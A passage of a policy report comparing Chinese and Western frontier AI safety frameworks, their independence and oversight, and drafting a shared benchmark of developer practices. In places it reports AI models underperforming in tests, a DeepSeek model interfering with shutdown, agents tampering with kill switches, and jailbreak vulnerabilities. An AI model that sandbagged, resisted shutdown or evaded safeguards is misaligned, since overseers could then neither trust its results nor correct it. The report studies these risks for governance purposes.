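| Measure | Numerical targets for those safeguards | None above 10% |
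| Consequence | A policy of halting development if safeguards fall short | 4 companies at 50%, 8 at 25% or less |

The answers are again weakest on the measure. Stelling and colleagues looked for targets such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%, and no company had one. An assessor who marks down the Shanghai framework for lacking numbers would have to mark down every company in the study too.

The halting policies are also weaker than they appear. xAI says only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system". OpenAI and Anthropic both had clauses that let them judge their safeguards partly against those of competitors, which could allow the whole industry to lower its standards together.

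The scores have limits. Companies earn points for describing a process, even a poor one, and a company with good private practices but a short public document will score badly. The researchers' organisation, SaferAI, helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The researchers also deliberately chose an ambitious benchmark, so a score of 18% doesn't mean that companies do 18% of what they should.

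Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, which it replaced in February 2026, and the new version could score higher or lower. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months and commissions an outside check about once a year on whether it followed its procedures. But version 2.2 committed the company to pause training more capable models if its safeguards fell short, while version 3.4 commits it to delay only in certain circumstances, such as when it clearly leads its competitors.

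### What the frameworks share

METR surveyed the same 12 companies in December 2025 and recorded which elements each company's framework contains, without grading them. All 12 include safeguards for deployment, some form of accountability and a process for updates. Nine set capability thresholds, nine set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development. Only seven commit to drawing out a model's full capabilities in testing, which guards against a model underperforming.

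The AIIA commitments have no thresholds and no halting conditions. Among the 12 companies in the survey, only Cohere's framework lacks all three of those elements, and Cohere also had the lowest score from Stelling and colleagues. A developer that followed only the AIIA commitments would therefore be roughly level with the weakest Western company that has published a framework, but still ahead of a company that has published nothing.

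Most of the biological thresholds quoted in the survey refer to someone without expert training getting real help with a known weapon, but they differ on who counts as a novice. Anthropic's example is a person with an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, while G42 means someone with "only introductory biology experience". Microsoft has two levels and treats help for a low-skilled person as more serious than help for someone with a scientific education. A model that helped only chemistry graduates would cross Anthropic's threshold but might not cross G42's.

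Having a novice threshold is well established among these companies, but they have not agreed on how to define it. This matters to anyone who wants to cite "industry practice" against a developer, because a Chinese developer that chose a different kind of novice for its yellow line would not be departing from any agreed standard.

### What international standards add

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares five company frameworks with international risk management standards, mainly ISO 31000 and its AI counterpart, ISO/IEC 23894. The study came from Oxford's AI governance initiative and partner institutions. SaferAI supplied contributors to both this study and the one by Stelling and colleagues, so their agreement is not wholly independent confirmation.

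The company frameworks and the standards had complementary strengths. The company frameworks have concrete features suited to frontier AI, such as capability thresholds and set points for testing, but they often leave out the reasoning. They may not define risk, justify their thresholds, or show how a test score translates into the likelihood and severity of harm. The standards cover all of this systematically, but they are abstract and were not written with frontier AI in mind. ISO reviews its standards every five years, a very long time in this field.

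For biology, this means that a threshold alone is not enough. If a company writes that its model must score below 60% on a test of laboratory knowledge, an outsider can check the score but cannot tell whether 59% is safe. Ziosi and colleagues want developers to link each threshold to a likelihood and severity of harm, and to state in advance what they will do when the evidence is insufficient. Having such a plan would have helped Shanghai AI Laboratory with its unresolved biology results in 2025.

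The TC260 framework resembles an ISO standard, with classes of risk, stages and grades but hardly any thresholds. TC260 revises it annually, which makes the process faster than ISO's. The Shanghai framework resembles a company framework, but its E-T-C analysis calls for some of the reasoning that Western companies tend to leave out. Stelling and colleagues found that only Meta's and xAI's frameworks included concrete threat scenarios or causal pathways.

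The standards also expect top management to provide enough staff and money for risk management. Most of the five company frameworks are vague about this or do not mention it, and the same is true of the AIIA commitments.

### Why the gaps fall where they do

Part of the pattern comes from how many companies each document covers. Anthropic can name the officer who approves a release because it is writing only about itself. TC260 writes for every AI developer in China, including companies whose models could not help anyone make a weapon, so it can hardly specify a particular officer or classifier.

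The TC260 framework is therefore more fairly compared with the EU Code, which also applies to many companies and sets no biological threshold of its own. But the Code requires each signatory to write one down. TC260 1.0 includes no request for anyone to set a threshold, which is a bigger weakness than not setting one itself.

Legal force can also make commitments less specific. California requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation. This gives companies a reason to keep their commitments, but also to word them loosely enough that they are hard to violate. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that detailed commitments may expose a company to liability. They rightly reply that accountability is the purpose of publishing a framework, but a company's lawyers may still prefer vaguer wording.

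Chinese rules are most exact about prohibited content. The guidance behind GB/T 45654-2025 set numerical pass marks for a provider's tests in this area. The standard alone attaches no consequence to those tests, but CAC's review before a public launch does. None of the Western frameworks in the table is as precise about biological weapons as the Chinese rules are about prohibited content.

Content is easier to test because the rules prohibit the answer itself, so a reviewer can read it and decide whether it breaks them. An answer about growing bacteria is harmful only if it gives a particular person help they could not otherwise have had, and finding that out may take a laboratory trial with novices. Chinese regulators have also had more reason to settle on a pass mark for content, given their long-standing priorities.

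Difficulty can't be the whole explanation. Counting how often a model refuses dangerous biology questions is no harder than counting how often it refuses political ones, and Shanghai AI Laboratory has already measured refusals in biology. TC260 could set a minimum refusal rate for weapons questions now, which would be crude but better than nothing. The same criticism applies to the Western companies, none of which has published a minimum refusal rate in its framework.

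### Is the vagueness deliberate?

Anthropic defends its general wording by saying that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" about which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold or which safeguards will be enough. It therefore asks developers for a strong argument that their systems are safe, and hopes to make its recommendations more specific over time. It acknowledges that two developers may have very different ideas of a good argument, and would like outside bodies to judge these arguments. Microsoft similarly says that qualitative thresholds "offer important flexibility" while understanding of the risks is still developing.

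METR set out to write a measurable biological tier but could not base it on an absolute level of danger. Its example instead treats a model as dangerous if it performs about as well on biology benchmarks as three earlier models whose developers took precautions because they could not rule out danger. This is a reasonable stopgap, but it relies on other companies' precautionary decisions instead of measuring the hazard.

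Unsettled science seems to excuse only some of the low scores. By copying the best of their peers, companies could reach only 39% on risk analysis and evaluation, where the science is unsettled, but 75% on governance, where the median is just 20%. Companies can appoint a risk officer, set up an internal audit and write down who can stop a release without a better theory of biological risk, yet most scored 0% on the first two.

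xAI's history is a reason for suspicion. According to Stelling and colleagues, its draft framework had specific capability thresholds, and the final version of August 2025 did not. Grok 4, which xAI had released the month before, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks. There may be an innocent explanation, but vague wording certainly became convenient at that point.

Developers can also be precise about what they will do while they are uncertain. OpenAI says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. A standing rule to do this would be easy to audit and would not require agreement about the exact danger.

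Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describe a goal that goes further. By 1 January 2027, the company's internal method for finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological safeguards was to match or beat everyone in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find them. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met the goal, after comparing its automated system with bounties that ran from April to September. Anthropic assessed its own result, and beating the programme's participants does not prove that the safeguards are good enough. But the goal has a party, a date, an action and a measure, and Anthropic wrote it when it said the science was too immature for detailed thresholds.

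An assessor can reasonably accept a vague measure for now, provided that the developer specifies it before testing. There is much less reason to accept vagueness in the other four parts. The AIIA signatories could agree now to withhold any model that fails its own company's test, whatever that test turns out to be. TC260 could tell every frontier developer to write down a biological threshold and file it with CAC before release, without knowing where the threshold should be.

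## Testing independence: who writes, who benefits and who checks

A biological threshold filed with CAC would reassure outsiders only if they trusted CAC to read it and act on it. A foreign auditor might reasonably doubt that, because CAC belongs to a government that wants Chinese AI companies to succeed. The auditor should also be wary of a threshold that an American company wrote for itself and can rewrite at will.

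People use the word "independent" for at least three different things, and a source can have one without the others.

- **Independence from developers:** did the companies that a requirement binds help to write it, or pay the people who did?
- **Independence from governments:** did a government with a stake in the result decide what went in?
- **Outside checking:** does anyone who doesn't work for the developer find out whether it complied?

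Each failure causes a different problem. Developers tend to soften requirements that could prevent a launch. Governments tend to add material that has little to do with the hazard, or to leave out what would embarrass them. Without outside checking, an assessor cannot infer how a developer behaved from even an excellent requirement.

### Who writes the Chinese documents

Sheehan and Singer report that companies helped write version 2.0 of the TC260 framework, but CAC guided the work. CAC's role is also visible in the release notice for version 3.0, which Xinhua carried from CAC's WeChat account. A company could argue for softer wording but could not insist on it. An acknowledgements page doesn't show who asked for what, so outsiders cannot tell whether the framework lacks thresholds because developers lobbied against them or because the committee was cautious.

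The AIIA commitments are less independent. The companies that make them belong to the alliance that published them, and CAICT, a state institute, runs it. Singer and colleagues describe the alliance as guided by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, whose job includes making the industry grow. CAICT is open about this priority in the preface to its January 2026 report. It begins with the State Council's plan to spread AI through the whole economy, and argues that the industry can develop well only if a "safety core" is built into the "development flywheel". That is a reasonable argument for safety, but it gives CAICT little reason to ask for a measure that would slow the industry's development.

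Shanghai AI Laboratory has interests both as a developer and as a state-backed body. Its co-author, Concordia AI, calls it state-backed in *AI Safety in China #19*, though the term does not specify how much of its budget is public money. The laboratory presents its 2025 test report as part of SafeWork, its "flagship AI safety research brand", which is based on the 45-degree law. That law lets capability advance as long as safety keeps up, which is convenient for a laboratory that works on both.

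In the open-weight framework, Concordia AI calls itself a "mission-driven, independent social enterprise", a description that does not name its funders. DeepSeek paid it for the November 2026 assessment, so at least some of its money has come from a developer, and an assessor who relies heavily on its work should ask where the rest comes from. Concordia AI's founder, Brian Tse, also holds several posts close to the institutions that the organisation writes about. GovAI's *Brian Tse* lists membership of the alliance's safety committee, an advisory role at the World AI Conference, work for a national think tank, an affiliation with GovAI itself and a former advisory post at the Partnership on AI.

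These ties don't seem to have stopped Concordia AI from criticizing both the 2025 commitments and the signatories' disclosures. Its founder sits on the committee of the alliance it is criticizing, so the criticism is better evidence of its independence than its description of itself as independent.

The open-weight framework has the most obvious conflict of interest. Three of its eight contributors work at Z.AI, which publishes open weights and would gain if regulators accepted the framework's case for openness. Tse and colleagues set out the benefits of openness before identifying any risks, and one benefit they list is spreading power beyond "a small set of powerful countries and labs".

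Some of the advice goes against Z.AI's interests, such as the test on a maliciously modified copy, which GLM-5.3 would have struggled to pass. Courts have long given more weight to statements that hurt the person making them, and an assessor can do the same here. The passages that suit Z.AI, such as the decision to leave out loss of control, deserve more scepticism.

The Chinese documents are not independent of one another either. Zhou Bowen directs Shanghai AI Laboratory and chairs TC260's working group on AI. Elmgren and colleagues also list Zhou and Wei Kai of CAICT among the leaders of CnAISDA. Concordia AI's staff contributed to the laboratory's test report, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*. If all three families of document recommend the same precaution, their agreement is closer to one well-supported opinion than to three independent ones.

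### Where national policy shows

National policy is easiest to see in TC260 3.0. In one sentence of its principles, TC260 gives development and safety equal weight, calls innovation the "first priority" (第一要务), and makes preventing risk the starting point and goal of governance. A developer choosing between a launch date and another month of tests could quote whichever part suited it. In a China Daily interview, Wen Yuheng sensibly reconciles these aims by matching the level of precaution to the level of risk, and says innovation without safety could become destructive. But this is Wen's reading, and the sentence itself does not specify how to balance the aims.

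Policymakers in other fields have seen good reason to separate promotion from regulation. The US Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 partly because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. TC260's position is less awkward because it only writes standards, but it writes them under a government that both promotes and regulates AI.

The passage on export controls is more openly political. TC260 accuses "certain countries" of maliciously cutting off the global AI supply chain, which almost certainly refers to American limits on chip sales. A chip shortage could interrupt a service that a hospital depends on, so there is some reason to call it a risk. But it would not help anyone build a weapon, and a developer with fewer chips might be less dangerous. The heading predates version 3.0, since DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024) includes supply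 chain security in its summary of version 1.0.

An assessor can drop this passage and still use the rest. The two entries just before it in version 3.0 cover hazards that are the same in China and the United States. These are flaws and back doors in chips, computing platforms and software components that an attacker could use to tamper with a model or steal its weights.

TC260's criticism of closed models is partly right, because outsiders do find these models hard to audit. But TC260 also counts it as a defect that users cannot adjust a closed model's safety mechanisms. That is a defect when an overcautious filter frustrates a novelist, but an assessor should want users to be unable to adjust safeguards against biological weapons. The complaint also favours the open models that Chinese companies mostly release.

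The principle on international cooperation describes the World AI Cooperation Organization as an "authoritative" and open platform. China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the organization in July 2025, with Shanghai as its provisional headquarters, but no part of a developer's safety practice depends on it.

These passages are easy to find and appear mostly in the principles and risk descriptions rather than in the instructions to developers. Omissions are more worrying because nothing in the text reveals them. The best protection is to compare the document's list of hazards with one written under a different government and ask about anything missing.

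### Who checks compliance in China

Until the assessment system that Chinese officials have described is running, a company can claim to follow the TC260 framework without anybody testing the claim.

CAICT is the checker for the AIIA commitments. 汪 reported that it plans to work "hand in hand" (携手) with the signatories on disclosure and testing. This cooperation may get companies to share more than they would with a hostile inspector, but it also means CAICT has to report on companies it works with. If CAICT publicly named a signatory that had fallen short, that would do a lot to remove doubt about its independence.

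The Shanghai framework leaves most checking to the developer's own committees. Concordia AI's assessment of DeepSeek went further. DeepSeek paid for it, but a report written to please the client would probably have played down the shutdown interference. State links do not rule out unfavorable findings either. *AI Safety in China #24* covers a state-affiliated think tank's critical tests of coding models.

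Testers with opposite interests are especially useful when they agree. CAISI, part of a US department that wants American models to win, and Concordia AI, working for DeepSeek, both found DeepSeek's models vulnerable to jailbreaks. They used different tests on different versions, but bias does not easily explain both results because their biases should point in different directions.

### Western sources under the same questions

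A safety framework that a company writes for itself is not at all independent of developers. Anthropic, for example, writes the *Responsible Scaling Policy* that binds it. The TC260 framework is more independent than any Western company framework, because a company such as Alibaba cannot amend it alone.

A company's power to amend its own framework matters in practice. Stelling and colleagues compared versions 2.0 and 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework and found that the newer one scored worse on how it defines thresholds and acceptable risk. It added discretionary language about updating safety cases and formally let the company justify a deployment by how little risk it adds compared with competitors' models. There may be decent arguments for each change, but the company made these changes itself and benefits from them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that such frameworks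 differ on basic points, including whether a developer might delete a model's weights or only pause.

The Frontier Model Forum looks like a more collective source. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded this industry body in 2023, and its members fund it. Agreement among several competitors is stronger evidence than one company's opinion, because a rival has no reason to endorse a precaution that merely suits someone else. But they all benefit from requirements they can already meet. The forum is roughly the AIIA without a state secretariat, so it is more independent of government but no more independent of developers.

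The EU Code of Practice has the best arrangements for authorship. The European Commission appointed independent experts to chair the drafting groups, and close to a thousand participants commented, including the companies that the Code would bind. Model providers also had separate workshops with the chairs. Industry therefore had many chances to weaken the text, but the experts who drafted it had no product to sell. The EU's AI Office also provides an outside check. The Code is not independent of government, since the Commission started the process and had to approve the result.

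Government institutes are the other obvious candidates. Britain's institute had an annual budget of £50 million and more than 100 full-time staff, according to Singer and colleagues, so it does not need fees from developers. But testing a closed model before release requires the developer's cooperation, which gives companies some influence over what the institute can examine. The institute also belongs to a government that wants AI investment.

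The American institute shows how quickly a change of government can alter a public body's position. Donald Trump rescinded the previous administration's order on AI within hours of taking office in January 2025. The institute's founding director resigned soon afterwards, and by June its name no longer included the word "safety", though it kept many of its functions. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* quotes Trump's later statement that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and describes his administration's review of models before release as "strident, if nominally 'voluntary'". An assessor who worries about national aims in a Chinese standard should also worry about them in American test results.

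| Source | Independent of developers? | Independent of governments? | Outside check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TC260 framework | Partly: companies contribute, CAC guides | No | Planned |
| AIIA commitments | No: signatories belong to the alliance | No: state secretariat | Weak: CAICT mostly collects companies' own accounts |
| Shanghai framework | Partly: one author builds models | Partly: one author is state-backed | Only if the developer arranges it |
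| Open-weight framework | No: Z.AI is a co-author | Partly: Concordia AI works with state bodies | Anyone can test published weights, but not the release decision |
| Western company frameworks | No | Mostly | Partly: the AI Office for signatories of the EU Code; some paid reviews |
| Frontier Model Forum | No | Mostly | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Mostly: independent chairs, heavy consultation | No | Yes: the AI Office |
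| British and American institutes | Mostly: they need companies' cooperation | No | They do the checking |

No source in the table passes all three tests, though the EU Code comes closest. No Western source has quite the same mix of authorship and state influence as the Shanghai framework, whose authors include both a state-backed developer and an outside organisation that often criticises developers.

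Western sources overlap as well. Yoshua Bengio chaired one of the Code's drafting groups and also leads the *International AI Safety Report*. The overlap also crosses borders. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI was on the writing team for the report's first edition and later gave feedback on the open-weight framework, so the report is not fully independent support when the framework cites it.

### Diplomacy or real concern?

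Some readers suspect that Chinese safety documents exist mainly to win China influence abroad. CnAISDA is their best example. In mid-2025 it had no staff or budget of its own, and its website was only in English. "Safety" comes before "development" in its English name but after it in the Chinese one. Singer and colleagues, who interviewed dozens of people, concluded that the government probably supported CnAISDA mainly to take part in global discussions.

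The TC260 framework also has a diplomatic purpose. According to the official release notice for version 3.0, the first two versions served to implement China's Global AI Governance Initiative. Lim (2026), in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, argues that Beijing wants an equal say when countries set AI standards. In September 2026, Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported a first AI dialogue between the US and Chinese governments while Beijing was courting other countries with open-source AI. Two months later, Euronews published *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). That contrast makes China look responsible and requires very little of it.

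Chinese experts were worrying about catastrophic risk well before doing so brought any diplomatic advantage. Singer and colleagues trace these worries to the late 2010s. Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, told a Shanghai audience in 2024 that without action "we are going to be eliminated". Brian Tse's op-ed for Time magazine, *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously*, makes the general case, although Tse leads an organisation whose work depends on people believing that claim.

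Evidence from the leadership is more valuable, especially when the audience was domestic. In April 2025 the Politburo held a study session on AI, only its second on the subject. The official summary called for systems of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. According to Concordia AI, Zheng Nanning, an expert who had briefed the Politburo, warned at that summer's World AI Conference about loss of control. TC260 3.0 then repeated the Politburo's list almost word for word in its principle on preventing loss of control. The repetition suggests that the passage was not meant only to impress foreigners, though it is hardly a sign of independence from the party.

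The party also has a selfish reason to worry. It has spent decades making sure nothing in the country escapes its supervision, and Sheehan and Singer point out that an AI beyond human control would be beyond the party's control too.

Chinese government bodies also differ in how they talk about AI risk. On 14 September 2026, a Foreign Ministry spokesman answered an essay on AI risk by Anthropic's Dario Amodei with a complaint about "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". On the same day, TC260 published version 3.0, with its own warnings about AI escaping human control. The spokesman may have objected mainly to Amodei's picture of a race between democracies and autocracies. Even so, a reader who saw only one of the two statements would badly misunderstand the official position.

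China's concern about AI risk seems real but secondary. Sheehan and Singer judged in 2025 that China still gave more weight to development than to risk, in practice as well as in rhetoric. As a smaller example, China's official arms control white paper warned about AI and dual-use chemicals but did not discuss AI's role in other weapons of mass destruction or in cyberattacks. This judgement would change if China gave up some development at home for the sake of safety, for example if a regulator delayed a flagship Chinese model because of a severe-risk test.

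An assessor can judge whether a practice is sound without settling the dispute over motive. An instruction to build an emergency shutdown is equally sound whether TC260 wrote it to prevent a disaster or to impress foreign governments. Motive matters more when predicting enforcement, because a government that mainly wants credit abroad has less reason to punish a company at home.

### Which failures disqualify a source

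Neither state authorship nor company participation in drafting should disqualify a source. HSE and ONR are state bodies too, and the British idea of good practice depends on a regulator's judgement. Engineers who have built a system often know best which precautions work. Undisclosed funding and overlapping authors are reasons to give a source less weight and to look for confirmation from someone with different interests.

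Three failures are more serious, though each disqualifies a source only for a particular purpose.

**A developer cannot rely on its own document to show that its conduct met good practice.** Neither Z.AI nor Anthropic should cite its own document, the open-weight framework or the *Responsible Scaling Policy* respectively, as outside approval of its releases. Either document can still be evidence against its author, and can support a case about another company. If an assessor used the open-weight framework to judge Moonshot, Z.AI's involvement would be a reason to treat the framework with caution, but not to exclude it.

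**A company's claim that it has kept its safety commitments is evidence of compliance only if someone outside the company has seen the records.** This applies to signatories of the AIIA commitments and to American companies that report meeting their own goals. The AIIA commitments themselves remain usable as a list of what each signatory promised.

**A requirement that serves a national aim and reduces no identifiable hazard should not count at all.** The test applies to individual passages, so it removes TC260's complaint about export controls and its praise for the World AI Cooperation Organization but keeps its instructions on shutdown and weapons data. An American framework that treated Chinese market share as a safety risk would lose that passage for the same reason.

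An assessor should exclude a source entirely if its sponsor could suppress unfavourable results and did so, because even the parts that looked sound would no longer be trustworthy. The public record does not establish that this happened with any of the Chinese documents. Such suppression would be difficult to detect from outside, so contracts like Concordia AI's with DeepSeek, which deny the developer a veto, are worth insisting on whenever a developer pays for its own assessment.

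## Building a shared benchmark that could include Chinese sources

The TC260 framework's instructions on shutdown and weapons data survive those exclusions, as do many passages in Western documents. An assessor could cite them one by one and defend each choice. A shared benchmark would save that work by listing the practices that any frontier developer should follow, wherever it is based. (It would judge developers, unlike the benchmarks that score models.)

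The draft below is an illustration. It has no official standing, and different source texts could change the results.

### An admission rule

A practice enters the benchmark if it meets three conditions.

- Sources from at least two legal systems require it.
- An outsider can check whether a developer has done it.
- No source forbids it.

The first condition deals with overlap between authors. If TC260 and the AIIA ask for the same thing, for example, they count once because both belong to the Chinese system.

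A "source" here is a text that a government, a standards committee or an industry body has issued for more than one developer. This definition excludes both Anthropic's own policy and the Shanghai framework. The second exclusion is less comfortable, but no authority has formally recognised that framework as good practice.

"Require" has to include voluntary instructions and promises, because very little Chinese guidance on severe risks is binding law. Each entry should therefore record how binding each of its sources is, since comparisons can easily obscure this. For example, the agent report in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) says that TC260 2.0 "mandates" circuit breakers, and puts this alongside the stop button in the EU's AI Act. The TC260 framework is voluntary, whereas the EU provision is law, though only for systems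 classed as high-risk.

That agent report is still the best starting point for a draft. It sets out ten principles for managing AI agents and, for each one, collects official texts from places such as China, the EU, Singapore and the United States, along with examples of what companies do.

### Eight practices put to the test

The table shows whether a Chinese source and a source from elsewhere support the same practice. "Weak" means only a less demanding version of the practice has support from both.

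| Practice | Chinese source | Source elsewhere | What an outsider can check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power to halt an agent | TC260 2.0: circuit breakers and one-click control | EU AI Act: a stop button for high-risk systems | A live shutdown test | Pass |
| Logs of an agent's actions | TC260 2.0: logs of system and user activity | EU AI Act: automatic logs for high-risk systems | Whether the log matches a known task | Pass |
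| Least privilege: an agent gets only the permissions its task needs | AIIA and ministry guidance on OpenClaw, an open-source agent | Singapore's governance framework for agents | The permissions, set beside the task | Pass |
| Written thresholds for severe risks | AIIA commitments: "realistic" baselines | Seoul commitments: thresholds for intolerable risk | A document dated before testing | Weak: some written limit on risk |
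| Testing for biological misuse before release | AIIA commitments: red-teaming, with no mention of weapons | Seoul commitments: assess severe risks before deployment | A test report dated before release | Weak: some safety test before release |
| Protection of weights | AIIA commitments: secure data and infrastructure | Seoul commitments: security for unreleased weights | Penetration tests and access records | Weak: ordinary security controls |
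| Incident reporting | TC260 1.0: prompt reports to the authorities | Seoul commitments: share sensitive details with trusted bodies | The dates of the incident and the report | Weak: tell the authorities about serious problems |
| Outside evaluation for severe risks before release | None yet; officials have described third-party checks | Seoul commitments: consider outside evaluations | The evaluator's contract and report | Fail |

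The three practices that pass could become clauses like these.

- **Halting.** Before an agent goes into service, whoever runs it shows that a person can stop it in the middle of a task. The evidence is a recorded test on the version in use.
- **Logging.** The system automatically records which tools the agent used and what it did with them. An inspector gives the agent a known task and compares the log with what happened.
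- **Permissions.** Whoever deploys an agent limits its tools and access to what the task needs. The evidence is a list of permissions with a reason for each.

The halting clause has the same weakness as TC260's one-click controls, because an agent that stops in a demonstration may still interfere with its shutdown later. Singapore's guidance addresses this by putting the kill switch on a separate system that the agent cannot tamper with. Casper and Mindermann also include company texts that agree. Huawei forbids agents on its operating system from disabling the functions that end a process, and OpenAI has written that an agent should be unable to stop a user from shutting it down. Company texts do not count under the admission rule, so the stronger clause still needs a second official source. The agent appendix in TC260 3.0 is the obvious place to look, because the Singapore report used version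 2.0 and came out two months before 3.0.

The logging clause has a similar gap. The Singapore report concludes that regulators are converging on logs that reveal tampering. The passages it quotes from the EU Act and from Chinese guidance support automatic and complete logs, but none of them mentions tampering.

All three clauses that pass are ordinary engineering precautions for agents, and companies have commercial reasons to adopt them. Casper and Mindermann describe doubts about reliability and security as a barrier to selling agents at all. A developer that adopted the other practices in full would be more likely to have to give up a launch or share a secret.

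#### How much depends on the rule

Admitting the Shanghai framework would change two results, written thresholds and biological testing, to full passes because the framework sets red and yellow lines. Under the present rule, a formal endorsement by TC260 would be enough to admit it. Zhou Bowen is well placed to propose an endorsement because he holds leading posts at both TC260 and Shanghai AI Lab.

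A stricter rule that counted only binding law would remove most of the table. China's planned mandatory standard on agents could restore the halting clause if the final version keeps the draft's provision on emergency shutdown.

The current rule allows a higher result for incident reporting. An assessor who can match TC260's instruction to a reporting duty in European or Californian law should upgrade the result and use that law's deadline.

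The third condition affects the wording of the clause on weights. A duty to protect all weights would conflict with open release, which Chinese policy encourages and the AIIA commitments expressly allow. Limiting the clause to unreleased weights avoids the conflict.

Even without China, outside evaluation could enter the benchmark if two other legal systems required it. CAC's pre-launch review would not help, because it mostly concerns content. A clause requiring developers to give internal data to foreign testers might also fail the third condition, because TC260 1.0 tells developers to follow China's rules on cross-border data transfers and export controls.

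No shared numerical limit, such as a maximum score on a biology test, comes close to passing. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why by sorting the field's unsolved problems into those where the science is unsettled, those where AI practice conflicts with established risk management, and those where people agree on what to do but do it badly. A benchmark can help with the last group, which probably includes keeping logs, but it cannot settle how much help with biology is too much for an AI model to give.

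### Where countries could adopt it

| Venue | China and the United States | What it can issue |
|---|---|---|
| ISO and IEC committees | Open to both, though the drafters vary by committee | Voluntary international standards |
| International Telecommunication Union (ITU) | Open to both | Voluntary technical standards |
| UN scientific panel | Experts sit on it; governments meet in a separate dialogue | Scientific assessments |
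| World AI Cooperation Organization | China is founder and host; the United States is not a founding signatory | Its planned functions include harmonising technical standards |
| Network of national AI institutes | The United States launched it; China's natural representative would be CnAISDA | Joint tests and evaluation methods |
| Singapore Consensus | Individuals from both | Research priorities and summaries of practice |

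#### The standards bodies

Auditors would probably give the most weight to a standard from ISO or its electrical counterpart, the IEC, since many companies already use such standards. But Ziosi and colleagues point out that existing AI standards, such as ISO/IEC 23894 and 42001, mostly address single-purpose systems. A committee would have to add the frontier practices, and ISO revises its standards slowly.

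The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, defines an agent as a system that perceives, plans, remembers and executes. The Singapore report already uses this definition, and TC260 is developing a basic specification for agent safety around almost the same four parts. A shared definition would also answer one of the objections to China's mandatory agent standard.

The three bodies announced a joint commitment to work together on AI standards at a summit in Seoul, according to ITU's *Key international organizations align on AI standards*. The commitment lowers the risk of competing texts but does not produce a frontier safety standard.

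Some Americans may distrust this route. In *全球人工智能治理趋势*, Yao and colleagues (2026) at Fudan University in Shanghai describe one American view that China already has a head start in several areas of international standards. An assessor should therefore check who drafted a standard as well as which organisation published it.

#### The United Nations and the Shanghai organisation

The UN panel could supply evidence for a benchmark but could not adopt one. Its 40 members come from many regions and disciplines, and their job is to assess the science independently. Governments discuss policy in a separate Global Dialogue, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. Yao and colleagues expect a more detailed report from the panel and a New York meeting in 2027. The United Nations' draft *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025) limits both bodies to non-military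 AI. This boundary is awkward for cyberattacks because criminals and armies can use the same model.

The World AI Cooperation Organization could go further. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes it in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) as an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai. RCC, a regional communications body, lists harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open source among the organisation's main functions.

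The problem with the World AI Cooperation Organization is its membership. Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to establish it on 16 July 2026, including Russia, Brazil, ten African nations and twelve Asian ones, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. Xinhua reported on 19 July that all the signatories were in Asia, Africa, Latin America and Europe, so the United States was not among them. 每经网 reported that Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania were among those that signed two weeks later.

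Xinhua reported that by 9 November the organisation had 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify the agreement. The Foreign Ministry's spokesman said its practical work would focus on cooperation and capacity building for countries of the Global South. That is a reasonable purpose, but quite different from checking whether a frontier developer tested for biological misuse. A benchmark adopted there would also lack the participation of the United States, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based.

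#### The national institutes and Singapore

The network of national AI institutes, by contrast, does the technical work that a benchmark most needs. In a December 2025 report for the World Internet Conference, Zeng, Wang and colleagues list it among American initiatives and say its cooperation covers joint testing of frontier models. CnAISDA was not set up to run such tests, so China would have to send one of CnAISDA's members, such as Shanghai AI Laboratory or CAICT.

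The Singapore Consensus has the broadest mix of relevant contributors. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to its 2026 edition, which grew out of a meeting on 18 and 19 May. They include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta, as well as Alibaba, Huawei, ByteDance and CAICT. People from the British, Japanese and South Korean institutes and the EU's AI Office also contributed, but nobody from CAISI did.

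Everyone took part as an individual, and the consensus calls itself "not a policy document", so a Huawei engineer's signature does not commit Huawei. The consensus's agent report describes its findings as exploratory. Concordia AI supplied one of the lead writers and part of the secretariat, so the report's reading of Chinese texts is not wholly independent of the people who wrote some of them.

The report cites an easily missed version of the Shanghai framework, the interim version 1.5 from February 2026, which is separate from the technical report with the same number. This version called for ways to undo an agent's actions as well as stop them. That requirement would strengthen the halting clause if an official source adopted it.

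The most practical course would be to draft the benchmark in a forum like Singapore's, which has experts from both countries but no authority, and then take it to an ISO and IEC committee, which can issue a standard that auditors will recognise. A drafting group that left out either country's experts would probably spend years defending its text to them.

### Could a Chinese standard count in California?

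A benchmark can have some legal effect without an international body. California's SB 53, which lets the state fine developers that break their own frameworks, also requires large developers to explain how they use national and international standards and industry consensus practice.

A Chinese source could fit any of the three descriptions, with varying difficulty.

GB/T 45654-2025 is a Chinese national standard, but a regulator might read the requirement as referring only to American standards. It also mostly concerns content. The TC260 framework is more relevant to severe risks, but it is guidance from a standards committee, not a standard.

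The AIIA commitments can more plausibly be called industry consensus practice, since 22 companies have signed them. One could object that agreement within one country doesn't amount to industry consensus, but this objection is weaker for practices that also appear in the Seoul commitments, which companies from several countries signed.

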